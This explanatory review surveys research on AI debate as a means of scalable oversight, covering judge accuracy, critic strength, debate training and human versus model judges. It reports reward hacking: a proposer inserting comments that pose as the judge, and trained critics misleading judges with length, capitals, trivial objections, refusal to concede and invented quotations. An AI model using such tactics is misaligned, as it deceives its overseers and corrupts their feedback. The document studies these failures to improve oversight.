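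*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compared models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o in debates based on DeepMind's format. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' strength made little difference. This held for TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA and even QuALITY, where the other studies found a gain. But with only 20 questions from each dataset, the experiment could easily have missed a 4-point improvement.

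### Does a better critic help?

Most of the more recent experiments replace debaters who must defend assigned answers with a proposer, which writes its own solution, and a critic, which comments on it. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. This is closer to how a developer would use debate, because the developer wants to improve the proposer's solution.

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used this format in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) to vary the strength of each side separately. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The problems came from competitive programming, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair of solution and critique. The team could then calculate which solution would win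 if the proposer chose among more solutions or the critic among more critiques.

With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 points on the visual puzzles. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy, even though the judge approved more solutions. Adding an ordinary critic removed that problem. Letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques then barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

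The results behind that average varied by problem. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding a case where the program fails. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre joined to two other points, miscalculated the true answer as 6, and conceded that the formula, which also gives 6, was right in that case. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic put the true answer at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, so the stronger critic was right that the formula fails in this case but had also miscalculated. On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and choosing the most persuasive critique made the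 proposer less accurate.

Arcadia Alignment does not consider the small average effect settled. The critics could not reason privately before writing, so they often listed several false flaws before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Choosing among 50 critiques is also a much weaker way to improve a critic than training it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a possible reason why critics help only in some cases. They tested five debater-judge pairs on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution. Their baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

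They scored the judge by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves of everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", precision is the share of such verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

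The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
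| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

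A debater that is better at solving problems is not necessarily a more useful critic. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and its judge solved 52%, but debate did not help. Qwen3.5-122B had a smaller lead over its judge, 74% to 65%, and debate did help. However, the three pairs that benefited from debate were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's lead over the judge from that of general ability.

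Elasky and colleagues changed the debater and the judge together, so their results do not show how a stronger debater would affect a given judge's accuracy. Their critics could also agree with the proposer. Their results depended on how well the critic could spot mistakes, whereas the 2024 Elo ratings measured how well a debater could persuade.

### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) directly tested the training question at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is like RLHF except that a model judges the answers. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models judging mathematics are easy to exploit in this way,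 even with ordinary wrong solutions.

The DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote each solution as the proposer and attacked it as the critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained, although Shah and colleagues had planned in 2024 to train judges. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

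The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third version, which rewarded the proposer for matching them. That version shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the imperfect judge and the true answers. The 2-point difference comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

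Debate and the baseline differed more after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This matters because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

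The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate. Both debaters improved early in training, but the judge did not become clearly more reliable. The benefit of debate here was preventing a decline, whereas Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose.

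Slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. But training the critic alongside the proposer also seems to matter, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment, however, found a fixed critic about as good as an improving one. The results may differ because a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N only chooses among solutions the proposer has already written.

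The value of a longer debate also depended on the judge's ability. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited it to 50 words, hacking began sooner. Letting the proposer answer the critic kept this weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy to nearly the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. The extra turn had not helped the normal judge, which matches the result of DeepMind's 2024 experiments.

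In a further test, the team used the true answers to train the critic alone. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Its trouble getting the judge to accept the truth resembles the judge's mistakes on DeepMind's logic puzzles in 2024.

### Critics that win by misleading the judge

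Debate training worked only after the DeepMind team limited the critic's visible text. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

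Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, announced catastrophic flaws, and raised trivial objections, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The default prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for defeating the proposer, so it almost stopped conceding. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

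Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about a dishonest critic than about the limits needed to prevent hacking, which may also block good criticism. After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first response, so the critic can argue one side regardless of the truth as long as the proposer learns to give correct solutions.

In a similar experiment, which the DeepMind team discusses as concurrent work, researchers trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they suspect that this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning. The DeepMind team's own model had more room to improve,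 both at solving problems and at criticising solutions.

The proposer's accuracy can rise under such a poor judge because training only needs correct solutions to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A judge that accepted every solution would be right 80% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from its rewards. The two 2024 studies measured the judge's accuracy, and an improvement in the proposer does not show that the judge has become more accurate.

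### People and models as judges

The training experiments relied on model judges, and people may react differently to the same arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and model judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a false belief.

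People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate ($p = 0.028$). With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and it finished only moderately above 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

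Model judges gave mixed results when the researchers did not prompt them with a belief beforehand. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debaters than people did. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.
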